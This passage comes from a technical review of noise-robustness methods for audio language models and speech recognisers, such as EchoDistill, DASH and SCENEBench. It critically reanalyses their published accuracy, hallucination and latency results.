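On Step-Audio 2 mini, EchoDistill raised this difference from 13.4 to 20.8 points. The trained model must therefore repeat its mistakes more often, have fewer questions that it answers correctly only under noise, or both. A fall in *L* could be an improvement if the model now also answers those questions correctly on clean audio, but the fall doesn't add correct answers on noisy audio.

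Luo and colleagues' second agreement score, "Noisy", compares the treated model's answers to noisy audio with the original model's answers to clean audio. For EchoDistill on Step-Audio 2 mini, this score is 73.7%, barely above the 72.8% before training. But the trained model's noisy answers match its own clean answers 80.3% of the time, so at least 6.6% of the clean answers must have changed, apart from small differences in which answers were readable. Most of the extra agreement seems to come from clean answers moving towards the noisy ones.

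Qwen2.5-Omni's answers to noisy audio moved 4.0 points closer to its original answers to clean audio, and its accuracy rose by almost as much.

By the same reasoning, SEEN changed at least 9.9% of Step-Audio 2 mini's answers to clean audio of everyday sounds. The model's answers to noisy audio moved 3.2 points further from its original clean answers, so the higher agreement between clean and noisy answers must come from changes to the clean ones.

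Luo and colleagues report that EchoDistill's accuracy, averaged over all models and subjects, is 1.6 points higher than that of STFT, the strongest of the other four remedies. But STFT's average of 59.8% is slightly below the 59.9% for using no remedy. More than half of EchoDistill's average gain comes from Qwen2.5-Omni on everyday sounds, where accuracy rose by 8.7 points. The other eight combinations of model and subject gained 0.7 points on average.

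### Accuracy on clean audio

EchoDistill raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on clean audio from 76.6% to 77.6% on the main 3,600 questions (interval for the gain: 0.3 to 1.7 points). On the 470 questions that Luo and colleagues used to test noise in the most important part of a recording, clean accuracy fell from 72.1% to 70.2%, or nine fewer correct answers. They publish no comparable clean results for the other two models, so for Step-Audio 2 mini we know that many clean answers changed but not whether they improved.

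The two versions of ordinary noisy training did worse on those 470 questions, losing 4.0 and 4.3 points on clean audio. On the main set, both exactly matched the untrained model's clean accuracy of 76.56%. This is surprising for two separately trained models, and is a reason not to rely on the main set alone.

Speech recognisers provide a more direct measurement of the cost. Baik, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, trained a small Nvidia recogniser on 960 hours of audiobooks, with and without added noise. These are its word error rates (WER), with babble meaning many voices at once:

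| Training | Clean audiobooks | Harder audiobooks | Babble at 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.00% | 4.45% | 19.11% |
| Noise at 0 to 15 dB | 2.07% | 4.35% | 13.78% |
| Noise at -5 to 10 dB | 2.14% | 4.40% | 13.06% |
| DASH, then noise at 0 to 15 dB | 1.96% | 4.15% | 13.11% |

Training on noisy audio added 7 to 14 errors per 10,000 words on clean audiobooks but prevented more than 500 per 10,000 in babble. It slightly reduced errors on the harder audiobooks. The loss of accuracy on clean audiobooks is so small that another training run might not reproduce it.

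Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the noise occurs. If training costs *c* points on clean recordings and gains *g* points on noisy ones, it pays off when the share *p* of noisy recordings is large enough:

$$p > \frac{c}{c + g}$$

For the milder noisy training in the table, the threshold is 0.07/(0.07 + 5.33), or 1.3% of recordings. In Pranida and colleagues' study, the Sundanese version of Whisper-large-v3 lost 0.4 points on clean speech and gained 38.5 at low SNR, so its threshold is about 1%.

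EchoDistill's figures are less favourable. It gained 6.0 points at -10 dB and lost 1.25 at 10 dB on the same questions. In a mixture of only these two levels, at least 17% of the recordings would have to be at -10 dB for the gain to outweigh the loss. But the loss at 10 dB may be due to chance.

DASH adds a stage before the ordinary training. It uses a student and a teacher as EchoDistill does, but the student learns to match the teacher's internal representations of the sound instead of its words. The teacher also changes slowly, moving 0.1% of the way towards the student's weights at each step:

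$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

Baik and colleagues conclude that this removes the trade-off. But the extra stage also gave the recogniser about 3,230 hours of additional speech. After both versions were then trained on clean speech, the one with noise had a WER of 1.99% on clean audiobooks, and one that masked parts of the spectrogram but added no noise had a WER of 2.01%. The benefit on clean speech therefore probably comes from the additional training, not from learning about noise.

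IBM took a simpler approach. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes training a recogniser on clean and distorted copies of the same speech, then averaging its parameters from before and after that training, with a mixing weight of 0.4. The team also tried rewarding the model for consistent predictions on the two copies, but dropped this because it didn't improve recognition. Rewarding consistency may therefore add little when the model already has the correct transcript for both copies.

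### When the background is the answer

In one of EchoDistill's training examples, the question is what is producing the sound. The correct answer is an airplane, and the added noise is water. A model that learned to ignore water altogether would do better on this question, but it would fail if someone asked whether a tap was running.

Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026), in *SCENEBench*, tested how well five models notice such sounds behind speech. They made 4,000 clips by mixing everyday sounds into recorded conversations. They first asked each model to describe everything audible, then asked directly about the background if the description had left it out. Finally, each model chose the background sound from four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

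| Model | Mentioned without prompting | Named by the second question | Chosen from four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.3% | 30.1% | 60.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.6% | 32.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemini | 8.6% | 10.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| DeSTA2 | 2.9% | 6.4% | 24.9% |

Audio Flamingo 3 picked the right sound in almost three quarters of the clips but mentioned it in only a fifth. The model must often have had enough information about the sound but left the sound out of its response. In 75% of the errors that Iyer and colleagues classified for this task, the model transcribed the speech and ignored the background.

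They conclude that models do much better when asked directly, but asking directly added less than four points for four of the five models. Most of the improvement came from the answer options. GPT-4o's 8.0% is far below chance, which suggests that it often declined to choose or answered in the wrong format.

The mixtures may also make the task unusually hard. On 20 natural recordings, unprompted mentions averaged 45%, compared with 13.6% on the mixtures, and GPT-4o chose the right option 70% of the time. In many natural clips, the background sound didn't last for the whole recording, so it was easier to notice. With only 20 clips, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the sounds were mixed at their original volumes or at equal levels.

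For a deaf user, it also matters whether a siren is getting closer. Iyer and colleagues simulated movement by making sounds louder, quieter, or alternately louder and quieter. The models described the movement correctly in only 6% to 16% of clips when they weren't asked about it directly, and in 20% to 57% when they were. Software that evens out the volume before the model receives the recording would remove the only clue to movement in this test.

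The models already favour speech over background sounds, so training them to ignore noise could make this worse. *SCENEBench* doesn't test this because it doesn't compare any model before and after such training. EchoDistill's gain on everyday sounds is mildly reassuring, but those questions are about the original sound, not the added noise. A direct test would include two questions about the same mixture, one for each sound. Yin and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by using the question to decide what to remove, but this doesn't help a user who hasn't thought to ask about a siren.

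### Losing real speech

A recogniser can avoid inventing text by writing less, but then it may also leave out words that someone said. In an extreme example from Aparin and colleagues, changing the activations in the first layer of Whisper-small's encoder lowered its hallucination rate from 72.6% to 0.9%, the lowest in their table. The same change raised the WER on clean audiobooks from 3.5% to 124%.

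Even a modest gain in robustness can greatly reduce accuracy. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala varied the threshold at which Whisper-medium discards text as non-speech, with and without their projection, which subtracts directions linked to hallucination. A lower threshold discards more text. The last column is calculated from their results, assuming that 10 of every 100 clips contain no speech and that an invented transcript is as bad as a rejected speech clip.

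| Setting | Text on non-speech clips | Speech clips rejected | Faulty results per 100 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, threshold 0.6 | 29.5% | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| Unchanged, threshold 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.8% | 2.0 |
| Projection, threshold 0.7 | 7.9% | 4.8% | 5.1 |
| Projection, threshold 0.6 | 5.1% | 7.0% | 6.8 |
| Projection, threshold 0.4 | 2.9% | 10.9% | 10.1 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 more than halved the invented transcripts and lost less than 1% of the speech clips. With speech in 90% of the clips, adding the projection did more harm than good. The projection would make more sense for recordings that are mostly empty, or where a person checks the rejected clips. The benefit of lowering the threshold also depends on the model. For Whisper-large-v3, lowering it to 0.5 reduced the average hallucination rate only from 47% to 46%.

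All the speech in that test came from audiobooks. Zolkepli tested something closer to a real recording by adding two seconds of quiet room noise before and after short spoken phrases. Whisper-large-v3 recovered 69.8% of the phrases without the noise and 68.5% with it. For the Malay version, which had been trained to output nothing during non-speech audio, the rate fell from 41.1% to 35.4%.

Zolkepli then trained Whisper-large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The quietest model had trained without the spoken phrases:

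| Training in the same configuration | Text on real recordings without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | WER, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% |
| With spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% |

The original model had a WER of 3.5% on the audiobooks, so the quietest version made more than three times as many errors. Adding the phrases improved their recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs and reduced invented text in 31.

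The spoken phrases clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that these particular phrases mattered. Adding them also reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so other speech might have worked as well. A developer who chose by training loss could easily have picked the wrong models, because training without the phrases usually gave a lower loss, since empty transcripts are easy to predict.

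Deleting suspicious phrases after transcription also risks removing real speech, since people do say "thank you". Barański and colleagues suggest checking a phrase against the recording before removing it. Software would match the phrase's speech sounds to the audio and look for sounds that fit poorly or last implausibly long or short. This could protect real speech, but heavy noise would probably make the check less reliable.

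### Computing time and delay

Denoisers differ greatly in speed. Zhang and colleagues processed 100 speech recordings in 2.2 seconds with wavelets, 23 seconds with STFT and 1,156 seconds with DFL, or almost 12 seconds per recording. They had to run DFL on a CPU because its software didn't support their graphics hardware, so its time is a poor guide to how fast it could run.

They report no additional time for SEEN, though it does need a little arithmetic. Fifty noise recordings give at most 50 noise directions, and subtracting them from a vector of 1,280 numbers takes about 128,000 multiplications. The main matrices in one layer of Whisper-large-v3's encoder need about 19.7 million, so the subtraction adds less than 1% to a layer's multiplications.

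EchoDistill and DASH require no extra computation in use because the teacher is needed only during training. Baik and colleagues found that their additional stage took half an hour, compared with 12 hours for ordinary training. EchoDistill's training is more demanding because the student generates several answers to each question and both copies of the model score them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this but don't give a figure.

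Other remedies require more computation when someone uses the model. A server can generate the eight answers in Li and colleagues' voting method in parallel, so the delay need not be eight times as long, but the method still uses much more computation. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's gated method transcribes some recordings twice, probably noisy ones more often, so the delay would tend to be longest for the recordings that are already hardest to transcribe.

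*Phonology-Aware Speaker Extraction Frontend for Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a system designed to make a similar tradeoff. The system isolates one speaker from a mixture of two, stopping early on easy mixtures and processing hard ones for longer. This should reduce the average amount of computation, but not the delay on difficult recordings. The paper leaves measurements of delay and energy use to future work.

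Speed matters most when the answer is a warning. In the background-sound test in *SCENEBench*, Audio Flamingo 3 took a median of 2.3 seconds to answer all the questions about a clip. DeSTA2 took 15.6 seconds, long enough for an ambulance travelling at 50 km/h to cover more than 200 metres.

### Results that belong together

For multiple-choice questions, the most useful results would be the five counts used in the earlier table for models A and B, measured before and after a remedy. Readers could then calculate clean accuracy, noisy accuracy and agreement, and see whether higher agreement came from repeated mistakes. Researchers should also report how many clean answers changed, because the five counts can stay the same while individual answers change.

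Tests of a remedy that suppresses text should measure both how often the model writes text when nobody is speaking and how much real speech it loses, using the same model and settings. The speech should include quiet voices with background noise, which the tests of projection and steering left out. For a general audio language model, the tests should also include questions about the background sound itself. Delays are comparable only when measured on the same hardware, and training time should be listed separately because it doesn't add to the delay of each request.

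Many of the differences in this section are smaller than two points, and most of the training results come from a single run. Repeating the training a few times would show which differences are real.
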